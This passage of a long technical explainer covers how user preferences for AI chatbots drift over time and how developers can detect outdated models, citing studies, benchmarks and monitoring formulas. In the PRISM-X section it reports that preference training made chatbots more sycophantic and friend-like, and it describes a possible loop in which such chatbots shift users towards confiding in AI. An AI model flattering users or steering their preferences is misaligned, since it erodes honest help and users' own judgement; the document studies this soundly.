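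Error that grows with a model's age is better evidence of drift, because random inconsistency makes a model about as wrong after a week as after a day. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. Among people with unstable answers and changing models, in three of four tests, error grew significantly with the number of questions since training. If the logarithms in their regression are natural, the error of models trained on the first session rose from about 24% to 30% over the next 120 questions in this group, and from about 14% to 17% in the most stable group.

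Growing fatigue could also raise the error, because tired people answer less predictably. One could check this by testing an old model and a newer one on the same session, as in the study of suicide-risk models described earlier.

### Stated preferences after 22 months

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up PRISM, a 2023 study in which 1,500 people described how an AI system should behave and rated answers from 21 language models. About 22 months later, 530 of them returned and saw their descriptions again. Of these, 488 (92%) agreed that the description still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

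However, 248 of the 530 participants updated their descriptions when invited to, changing 121 characters on average. Some only corrected the wording, while others relaxed a rule or asked for more attention to accuracy. The wish for guidance tailored to the user was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

These results are compatible with those on kidney patients, because the kidney study asked people to make difficult choices between particular cases, while this one asked whether they still endorsed a general description. Someone can believe for years that an AI should be honest and friendly and still be unsure which of two answers is better. The returning participants also saw what they had written, which may have encouraged them to agree with it, whereas the kidney study disguised its repeated questions.

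*PRISM-X* shows that the two kinds of stability can differ within the same people. Participants talked to four chatbots, then rated each one from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The chatbot they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, even though both judgements were about the same conversations. A reward model learns from judgements like these, so lasting agreement with a general description doesn't guarantee that its training data are consistent or up to date.

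Kirk and colleagues also tested whether old comparisons were still useful. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on the 2023 data. In 2025, participants saw answers from four chatbots without knowing which was which and chose their favourite.

| Chatbot | Share of first answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Trained on the comparisons, with adjustments for each person | 31.8% |
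| Trained on everyone's comparisons together | 28.5% |
| Original chatbot | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the person in its instructions | 17.7% |

Comparisons almost two years old had kept some of their value. How much they had lost is unknown, because no chatbot was trained on 2025 comparisons. Part of the trained chatbots' advantage came from writing longer answers, since each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. People's preference for longer answers may well change more slowly than their opinions about what those answers should contain.

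Training also made the chatbots more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Participants gave higher ratings to both traits. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may harm users over longer periods. If they do, this is a Goodhart failure that newer comparisons would not correct, because people in 2025 still rewarded them.

### Preferences that change through use

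Using a chatbot can change what people want from one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

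This gap shows that the conversation affected people's preferences, but most of the gap seems to come from the conversations with humans. The study reports how many people chose and received each partner, which allows a comparison with people's initial choices.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

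Talking to a stranger may have reassured people, who afterwards considered human partners much less judgemental than they had expected. The two percentages in each row are also not perfectly comparable, because the question about next time concerned a future experience. A group that had no conversation would have shown how answers change between the two questions without one, but there was no such group.

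A longer experiment by Shi and colleagues, in collaboration with OpenAI, gives better evidence that AI use shifts preferences towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The effect depended on which conversation topic people were randomly assigned.

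| Assigned topic | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Outside events would have affected all three groups, so the difference between them suggests an induced shift. But the personal-topic and non-personal-topic groups already differed by 11.4 points before the experiment. With about 330 people in each group, chance alone would rarely cause such a large difference. The study enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, so perhaps different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but those who stayed may still have differed in other ways. The study also relied on what people said they would do and didn't track whom they later turned to.

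Preferences shifted more among people whose chatbot often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This is only a correlation, and people who wanted emotional support may have prompted such replies. Together with *PRISM-X*'s results, it suggests a possible feedback loop in which training on people's choices makes chatbots friendlier, friendlier conversations make people more willing to confide in an AI, and these people then supply the next comparisons. Neither study tested the whole loop. If the loop exists, retraining on recent comparisons would record the new preferences accurately without showing that the chatbot had helped to create them.

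### Assistants that miss a change

A chatbot that remembers past conversations can also form a model of each user. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice when a change in a user's life has made an old preference obsolete. In the main example, a woman enjoys Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers with questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. Later she asks whether a leader should be respected or liked. An assistant that replies with more questions has remembered her old preference correctly but has not updated its model of her.

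The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. The language model must choose the best of five replies, and where a preference has changed, one wrong reply usually fits the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models tested, with 52.8% correct. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five language models, some of them among the 25, had all answered wrongly without the conversation history.

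Most of these errors aren't specifically failures to update. Models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. If they had chosen evenly among the four wrong replies, 25% of their errors would have matched the old preference, but the actual average was 29.2%. This bias was modest but appeared in all 25 models. When the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, 47.7% of errors matched the old preference.

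A further test on 200 questions helps explain the failures. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to the change. The models answered 27% and 58% correctly, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. The models therefore had the relevant facts but failed to infer the change from them.

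Search tools didn't help either. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. A conversation about a promotion doesn't mention a preference for direct advice, so a search for that preference has little to match.

But sticking with an old preference is often reasonable. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated preferences that a planned event might affect, before the event and about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may have been inconsistent answers like those in the kidney study.

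The simulated life events changed preferences only 15% of the time, but 59% of the benchmark's questions concern a changed preference. An assistant that assumed a promotion had changed nothing would therefore often be wrong on this test, even though it would usually be right about real people. Human annotators who read about the life event chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. But they were choosing from a list of possible preferences, which is easier than noticing unprompted that anything has changed. An assistant that is unsure could ask the user.

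### Discounting old comparisons

Son and colleagues propose a way to keep the training itself more current, called non-stationary direct preference optimisation. It records the date of each comparison and gives older ones less weight. In terms of a reward model, it minimises

L(r) = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) × log σ( r(x_i, a_i) − r(x_i, b_i) )

Here a_i is the answer that someone preferred to b_i at time t_i, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If time is in months and γ is 0.9, last month's comparisons have a weight of 1 and those from a year earlier have a weight of 0.28. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary preference training.

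In the example of formal and chatty answers, setting γ = 0.9 gives the second year 78% of the weight. The weighted share of people who prefer formal answers falls from 55% to 41%, so chatty answers now score higher. With τ = 0.1, about 97% of the chatbot's answers are chatty, and 69% of users get the style they prefer, up from 35%.

Discounting wastes data if preferences have not changed. The effective number of comparisons is the square of the sum of their weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights. The table applies this formula to the same 2,400 comparisons over two years.

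| γ per month | Effective number of comparisons | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | None |
| 0.9 | about 1,620 | 22% |
| 0.5 | about 300 | 183% |

Son and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary direct preference optimisation when there was no drift. This is plausible for a large dataset and a γ close to 1, because enough data remain. Losing data would be more serious for rare topics. If only 24 of the 2,400 comparisons concern one kind of question, a γ of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of three comparisons.

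The same γ also applies to every topic, though people's views on a current political dispute probably change faster than their wish for correct arithmetic. Choosing γ well requires knowing how fast preferences drift, and the kidney study shows that drift is hard to distinguish from inconsistency. If people's answers vary only at random, older answers are as informative as recent ones, and a developer should average over all of them.

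Son and colleagues created artificial drift for their experiments by changing the labels in existing datasets over time, for instance by switching from one reward model's judgements to another's. In these tests their method did significantly better than methods that ignore time, but the result doesn't show how much it would help with real comparisons. The chatbot also stays fixed after training, so it starts with more current preferences, but they still become outdated, as any other chatbot's do.

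Discounting cannot distinguish induced shift from outside drift either. If using AI has made people more willing to confide in it, the method gives the most weight to their preferences after that change. In the terms of the dynamic-reward decision processes discussed earlier, it treats present preferences as the correct ones.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers sometimes give a language model a description of a person and ask it to answer questions as that person would. This is much cheaper than a survey, but it uses the language model as a model of the population, and its data end at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from.

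Kirk and colleagues tested the idea by repeating their experiment with simulated participants. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o simulated each person using their demographic details, account of their values and 2023 description of ideal AI behaviour. In one version, it ranked the four chatbots after reading the person's real conversations with them. In another, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with them. The table shows how often each method identified the chatbot that the real person ranked first.

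| Method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Always name the chatbot adjusted for the person | about 33% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The 33% is an estimate from the study's odds ratios. By those ratios, the adjusted chatbot was 1.7 times as likely as the original to come first, the jointly trained one 1.6 times and the one with a description 0.8 times, so the adjusted chatbot's share is 1.7 / (1.7 + 1.6 + 1 + 0.8). So when GPT-4o had to simulate the whole interaction, its predictions about individuals were no better than naming the same chatbot every time.

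Its totals were much better. Across all participants, the simulated strengths of the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 or higher with the real ones. But a correlation across four items is weak evidence, and the version that read real conversations put the top two chatbots in the wrong order. The simulation might still help a company find out which chatbot is more popular overall, but adapting a chatbot to each user requires predicting individual choices.

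The simulated participants also raised different topics from the real ones. They favoured lasting policy debates, such as universal basic income. Only real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. The assassination happened after GPT-4o's training cutoff, but the other topics were in the news long before it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training made GPT-4o avoid raising the older topics. A newer language model's training data would include the assassination, but the model might avoid the other topics just as much.

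An outdated simulated panel can therefore miss real changes in opinion or show changes that never happened. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time. Real people chose those positions 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. If a bias this large also affected survey questions, moving an option from first place to last between two surveys would lower its simulated support by about 38 percentage points, even if nobody had changed their mind.

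Researchers can solve this problem by putting the options in random order, but replacing the language model between surveys can create a false trend too. Suppose that 50% of people support a policy in both years. If the first year's model overestimates support by 3 points and its successor underestimates it by 4, the panel's results will show a fall of 7 points. Using the same model in both years would avoid this error. But if its training ended before the second survey, its answers could reflect later events only if researchers described them in the prompt, and which events they chose could affect the results.

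Simulated users can also mislead developers about feedback between a chatbot and its users. In real conversations, a chatbot tended to become more sycophantic after its user did, with a regression coefficient of 0.151. When GPT-4o simulated the users from written profiles, the coefficient was −0.084, so a developer relying on that simulation would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot tends to become less sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulators now exist, and these may behave more like people.

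## Detecting that a model fits a past population

Developers can check whether a model is out of date by monitoring its inputs, its predictions, the outcomes, or the value of the decisions based on it. Inputs and predictions are available immediately but are weak evidence of whether the model still works. Outcomes and the value of decisions are better evidence but can take months to measure.

| What developers observe | Question for the video service | Available | Main weakness |
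|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Do viewers have the same ages and habits as last year? | At once | Harmless changes cause alarms, and some harmful ones don't |
| Predictions | Have the predictions changed or become less certain? | At once | They depend only on the inputs and the model |
| Outcomes | Has the model's error risen? | After the outcome | Delay, and error can rise without decisions becoming worse |
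| Value of decisions | Are the chosen videos as good as the model predicted? | After the outcome, often with a survey | Requires a measure of the target |

### Two-sample tests on inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Developers measure the difference between a sample of old inputs and a sample of recent ones. They mix the samples, split the mixture at random many times, and measure the difference each time. In a 5% test, they flag a change if the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. When there are many features, they can instead train a classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones. If it does better than chance on data it wasn't trained on, the distributions differ.

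Suppose 50 of 100 viewers were under 30 last year and 20 of 100 are now. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the test raises an alarm. But in the talent-show example, the model is still right about each age group after this change, and last year's rule is still the best one. Larger samples cause more alarms of this kind. With a million visits from each year, a rise in the share under 30 from 50% to 50.2% would usually be enough to raise one.

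*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example of a harmless label shift. Cases form two clusters, one for each outcome, and the share in one cluster falls from 70% to 30%. A boundary between the clusters separates them as well as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend more on whether a shift is harmful than on its type.

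### Why tests on inputs can miss concept drift

A test on inputs can also miss a complete failure. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, and a model predicts Y = X. Let T be any number calculated from n inputs, and let the test raise an alarm when T exceeds c.

Last year Y = X, and this year Y = 1 − X, so the model's error has risen from 0 to 100%.

P0( T(X1, …, Xn) > c ) = Pt( T(X1, …, Xn) > c ), because X has the same distribution in both years.

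An alarm is therefore exactly as likely after the drift as before it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects this drift 5% of the time, however much data it uses. Tests on the model's predictions or confidence do no better, because both are calculated from the inputs. The same holds when tastes cross over in the talent-show example, since half of the viewers are still under 30.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this result for scores that predict a model's errors from its inputs. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes (pure concept drift), no combination of these scores does better than chance at detecting the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test in which pure concept drift left all of its monitoring measures exactly unchanged. This result follows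 from the mathematics, so the test confirms only that the software works as intended. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes how fraudsters can cause such drift on purpose by changing their methods while keeping the distribution of inputs the same.

Concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that developers can detect drift in these cases without outcomes. But they detect it only through the change in the inputs, which may be small even when the harm is large. Recording more features can help. If viewers who are tired of the talent show start searching for documentaries, the change will appear in their search histories but not in their ages.

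Once outcomes are available, developers can run a two-sample test on inputs and outcomes together. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing the joint distribution for concept drift. But covariate shift also changes the joint distribution, so developers have to rule that out too.

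### Monitoring predictions and explanations

Monitoring predictions avoids some alarms about harmless changes, because a change in a feature the model ignores doesn't affect its predictions. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, goes further by comparing how much each feature contributes to the predictions on old and new data. Suppose a viewer's age used to add 20 points to a base rate of 50% and the time of day subtracted 10. If age now adds 10 points and the time of day adds nothing, the prediction is still 60%, but the features' contributions have changed. Mougan Navarro found that comparing contributions was more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than methods based on distribution shift alone. This comparison still can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

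Predictions can also change because a provider has replaced or adjusted the model. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Running the model regularly on a fixed set of old inputs helps distinguish changes in the model from changes in the population, though some language models also vary their answers at random.

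### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the old data equally well and still disagree about unfamiliar cases. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this disagreement as a warning sign. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case. The deployed model uses their average.
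2. Take a sample of old cases that were not used for training. Draw many alternative sets of predictions for them, and record the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeat this with many samples to see how much disagreement is normal.
3. After deployment, do the same with a sample of new cases of the same size. Raise an alarm if the highest disagreement is in, say, the top 10% of the values from the old samples.

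For example, if the highest disagreement was below 9 out of 50 cases in 90% of the old samples, a new sample with 12 disagreements triggers an alarm. The test requires no outcomes, and developers don't need to keep the training data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on shifts known to harm a model. The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during monitoring, and with the classifier version of the two-sample test. Each cell gives the share of shifts detected with 10 cases and with 50.

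| Shift | D3M | Detectron | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at different hospitals | 38%, 69% | 24%, 82% | 15%, 98% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40%, 74% | 37%, 83% | 3%, 4% |
| Lymph node images from different hospitals | 89%, 99% | 97%, 96% | 11%, 59% |

On the heart data with 50 cases, D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a hospital might by chance get a monitor that performs much worse than average.

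In another test, a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 performed almost as well on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed clearly worse on groups with more and more older patients, and D3M and the other methods detected this.

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M. This version searches all models that fit the old data well for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model, instead of drawing predictions at random. For yes-or-no predictions under covariate shift, Nguyen and colleagues prove that its false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level if there is enough training data. Given enough new cases, it also reliably detects a harmful shift if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old. If the maximum disagreement is not higher, it may do little better than chance,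 however many new cases there are.

In these guarantees, a "harmful" shift is one that increases disagreement, which need not mean that error has risen. Nguyen and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the true relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Under this assumption, a rise in error implies that some well-fitting model disagrees more with the deployed one. For the converse, they require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. The condition can therefore never be met, and the proof does not show that more disagreement means more error.

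The guarantees don't cover pure concept drift. When age groups swap tastes, models trained on last year's data all still predict that young viewers like the talent show, so the disagreement between the models stays at its normal level.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a model had an error rate of 10% when it was new, and its developers want to detect a rise to 13%. They choose a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, which means a 5% chance of an alarm if the error is still 10% and an 80% chance of one if it is 13%. The number of cases they need is approximately

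n = ( 1.645 √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 √(p1(1 − p1)) )² / (p1 − p0)²

where p0 is the old error rate and p1 the new one. This gives

n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336)² / 0.03² ≈ 670

The calculation treats the old error rate as known. If developers have to estimate it from a sample, they need about 1,400 cases from each period.

A hospital that sees 20 patients a day needs 34 days to collect 670 cases. If the outcome is survival after 90 days, it must wait another 90 days for the last result. The alarm then comes about 124 days after the error rose, by which time the model has made almost 2,500 predictions at the higher error rate. Seeing more patients a day would shorten the collection time but not the 90-day wait.

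Smaller rises in the error rate take far more data to detect. A rise from 10% to 11.5% takes about 2,600 cases. If the rate rises from 10% to 13% in only a tenth of patients, the overall rate goes up to just 10.3%, which takes about 62,000 cases to detect. Testing that tenth separately still takes only 670 of its members, or 6,700 patients in all, but the hospital must know which group to test. This matters for Goodhart failures because they can be concentrated among the few items with the highest scores.

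### Sequential tests for harmful shift

The figure of 670 assumes that developers test once. If they run a 5% test on a new batch of cases every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, even if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that developers can check after every case. They first choose a tolerance, the rise in error they are willing to accept, and raise an alarm when

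L(t) > U + tolerance

U is an upper confidence limit on the old error rate, and L(t) is a lower confidence limit on the average error over the first t cases since monitoring began. An ordinary 95% limit has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone calculates it. L(t) comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits with a chance of, say, 2.5% that any of them is ever wrong. If U also has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any shift, including gradual drift, as long as the loss has a known range and the cases are independent.

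Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give an approximate formula for the delay of such a test:

cases until the alarm ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( λΔ − ψ(λ) v ), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

Here δ is the permitted chance that the lower limit is ever wrong, Δ is how far the present error rate is above the alarm threshold, v is the variance of a single error, and λ is a setting that developers choose in advance. The table applies the formula to an error rate that has risen from 10% to 13%, with δ = 5% and the best λ for each case. It assumes that developers know the old rate exactly and that the rise came before monitoring began.

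| Tolerance | Error above the threshold | Cases until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points | about 880 |
| 1 point | 2 points | about 1,890 |
| 2 points | 1 point | about 7,170 |

Uncertainty about the old error rate delays detection further, just as a higher tolerance would. With 10,000 old cases, a simple 97.5% confidence limit is 1.4 percentage points above the measured rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter limits where possible.

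The delay can be much longer if the model worked well at first, because L(t) applies to the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points, and the error rate is 10% for 200 days and then rises to 13%. The average passes 12% only after another 400 days, so the test is unlikely to raise an alarm before then.

One solution is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any test does. Running so many tests will eventually produce a false alarm, which means developers have to judge this procedure by the average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another procedure for detecting changes at unknown times, and shows that its expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in loss.

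This kind of test measures harm only by the chosen loss. If the talent show loses popularity with everyone, the test can raise an alarm about the model's predictions even though last year's rule is still the best one.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

True outcomes are often expensive, for example when a doctor has to review every scan. Zhang and colleagues' method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. To estimate the error rate, it uses the same correction as PPI++, the method that Chen recommends for surrogate indices:

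η × (error on unlabelled cases, judged by synthetic labels) + (true error on labelled cases − η × error on labelled cases, judged by synthetic labels)

η controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. If the synthetic labels give an error rate of 9% on the unlabelled cases and 10% on the labelled cases, and the true rate on the labelled cases is 14%, the estimate with η = 1 is 9 + (14 − 10) = 13%. Zhang and colleagues apply the correction at each time step and build the same kind of sequential test on the corrected estimates.

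The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the synthetic labels are, because the true labels correct them on average. If tastes reverse and the labelling model still reflects last year's, the synthetic labels stop being useful. The method can detect this in recent labelled data and reduce η. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of all cases, as with PPI++.

In the experiments, each time step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The image test added more and more noise to the pictures. The language-model test introduced questions that the monitored model could not answer correctly.

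| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm with true and synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

Synthetic labels shortened the delay by about a fifth for images and an eighth for the language model. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the image test. In the language-model test, better labelling models shortened the delay more. With η fixed at 1, the alarm came at about step 528 with the smallest labelling model, barely earlier than with true labels alone, and at about step 461 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Adjusting η to recent data brought the alarms forward to steps 509 and 450.

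Synthetic labels reduce the variance of the estimate, but they also widen the range of values it can take, and the confidence limits have to allow for that. Zhang and colleagues show that synthetic labels shorten the delay only if the variance falls enough to compensate.

Their experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm and assigned 20 of those 25 percentage points to the limit on new data. Reducing the 20 points to 2.5 would make the delay about 2.3 times as long for the same λ, according to their delay formula. If true labels arrive 90 days late, the correction is also 90 days late.

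### Comparing the deployed model with a refitted one

A higher error rate may only mean that recent cases are harder to predict. To check this, developers can fit the same kind of model to recent data and test the old and new models on the same set of even later cases, as Xiong and colleagues did for suicide-risk models. A similar check compared Google Flu Trends with a simpler method, a projection from old CDC data. Guan and colleagues cite research on clinical decision support in which models trained on older records did worse than models trained on more recent records.

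The comparison needs few test outcomes if both models give yes-or-no answers. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements show which is more accurate. Suppose the old model is wrong on 13% of cases, the refitted one is wrong on 10%, and they disagree on 5%. The refitted model is then right in four out of five disagreements. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 20 disagreements, which take about 400 cases to find. But refitting the model requires a much larger number of recent outcomes, and these arrive with the same delay as before.

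The refitted model may also do worse just because there is less recent data. To allow for this, developers can fit a third model to an equally small sample of old data. If the refitted model beats the third, the age of the data matters, even if neither beats the deployed model.

Developers should compare a model's decisions, as well as its errors, before and after refitting. When tastes cross over, refitting improves both, but in the fading-show and radiotherapy examples it makes the predictions more accurate without changing the decisions.

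### Comparing promised and realised value

If a refitted model does better than the old one, the old one is out of date, but this doesn't show whether selecting high scores made the problem worse. To check, a service can group the items it selected by score and compare predicted with actual value in each group. The table makes this comparison for three kinds of drift from the earlier discussion of Goodhart failures, using scores that were exactly right last year.

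| Score (promised value) | Realised value, every video loses 0.5 | Realised value, random changes (r = 0.8) | Realised value, viewers tire of exciting videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

A gap that widens with the score, as in the last two columns, suggests a Goodhart failure. Whether the service should select less strictly depends on the realised value itself, which falls at high scores only in the last column.

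The closest published form of this check seems to come from online advertising. Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, compare predicted with actual click rates among the ads that a system selects. Their main measure is

(total of predicted click rates / number of actual clicks) − 1

A second measure makes the comparison separately for each band of predicted click rates. Without a correction, the main measure consistently showed an error above 3% on a large real dataset. But these measures are used to correct bids, on the assumption that the relation between ads and clicks has not changed.

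Predicted click rates can exceed actual click rates even without drift. Suppose every ad has a true click rate of 50%, and a model predicts 60% or 40% for each with equal probability. The predictions are right on average. If the system picks the ad with the higher prediction out of two, that prediction is 60% three times out of four, so the average prediction for the selected ads is 55%. With ten ads to choose from, it is almost 60%. The actual click rate is 50% in every case.

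A gap between predicted and actual outcomes is evidence of drift only if it was smaller when the model was new. Suppose a service predicts what share of viewers will say they were glad to have watched a video, and then surveys them. The gap is the predicted share minus the actual share.

| Videos selected | Gap when the model was new | Gap now | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 1 point | 2 points | 1 point |
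| Top 10% | 3 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| Top 1% | 4 points | 12 points | 8 points |

Noise in the scores can explain the 4-point gap in the top 1% at the start, while drift may explain the later increase of 8 points. The service must measure the earlier gaps on videos and viewers that were not in the training data, or they will be too small. It also needs about 600 answers in each group to measure a share near 50% to within 4 points.

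Fan and colleagues estimate the noise by retraining the model, for instance with different random seeds, and measuring how much its predictions vary. They then move the scores towards their average, which doesn't change the ranking. This correction can't remove errors due to drift, because models retrained on the same old data all fit the same outdated population. A gap that remains after the correction could therefore come from drift or from other errors the models share.

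A change in the mix of cases can widen the gap too. An advertising system learns from ads it has already shown, so it may be wrong about kinds it has rarely selected. A proportional decline has a similar effect. If viewers have less free time and finish 10% fewer videos of every kind, a predicted rate of 40% is 4 points too high and a predicted rate of 80% is 8 points too high. The ranking is still right, and lowering every prediction by a tenth corrects the error.

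Promotion can hide a gap because the extra viewing offsets some of the value the highest-scoring videos have lost. Comparing videos shown in the same position reduces this problem. A service that normally shows only high-scoring videos must also show some others, preferably chosen at random, to measure the gap at lower scores.

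## Telling outside drift from change the model caused

The checks described so far can show that a model no longer fits its population, but not whether the model caused the change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that feature drift alone does not identify its source. The type of shift doesn't identify the source either. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a triage model that changes the times at which patients arrive at a hospital. This is a covariate shift, but so is the ageing of the local population, which no model caused. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) likewise concludes that two drifts with similar statistical signatures may need very different responses.

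### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month, and a model flags 200 of them as likely to be readmitted within 30 days. A follow-up appointment halves a patient's risk of readmission. Before the hospital had the model, doctors scheduled follow-ups for a fifth of patients, regardless of risk. Now they schedule them for 90% of flagged patients and nobody else.

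| Patients | Risk without follow-up | Risk with follow-up | Readmitted before the model | Readmitted with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged | 40% | 20% | 72 (36%) | 44 (22%) |
| 800 others | 10% | 5% | 72 (9%) | 80 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 16% | 8% | 144 (14.4%) | 124 (12.4%) |

The model prevents 20 readmissions a month and saves 20 appointments. But only 22% of flagged patients now return, compared with the 36% the model predicted from past data, and its AUC drops from 0.68 to 0.59. As in the heart-attack example, a hospital that monitored only these figures might withdraw a useful model.

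Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, derive the general formula. If a share π of similar patients get treatment, their average outcome is

(1 − π) × outcome without treatment + π × outcome with treatment

For flagged patients this is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%. A change in π alone therefore creates concept drift, even if the patients and their response to treatment stay the same.

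Refitting the model makes its predictions accurate again but can undo its benefit. The refitted model predicts a 22% risk for flagged patients. If doctors schedule follow-up only for patients above 25%, nobody gets an appointment and readmissions rise to 160, more than before the hospital had a model. The next refit restores the appointments, and the cycle repeats. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this "naive" replacement because the new model also learns the effects of the old one.

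If doctors treat patients in proportion to predicted risk, the predictions may settle at the wrong level. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A stable model might predict 30%, which prompts milder treatment than the patient's untreated risk calls for.

The same fall from 36% to 22% could have an outside cause. If doctors had ignored the model and a new home-nursing service had lowered flagged patients' risk, refitting would be the right response, because these patients would need an appointment less.

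### Holdout groups

Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can't separate outside drift from change the model caused. As van Amsterdam and colleagues note, other policies may change at the same time, and outcomes may already have been rising or falling. Hardt's estimate of feedback from successive models has the same weakness.

A holdout group is a random sample of people whom an organisation keeps from the model's influence. In the readmission example, their doctors would not see the risk score but could still offer every treatment. As in an A/B test, outside events should affect both groups equally, so that

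model's effect = present outcome in the exposed group − present outcome in the holdout group

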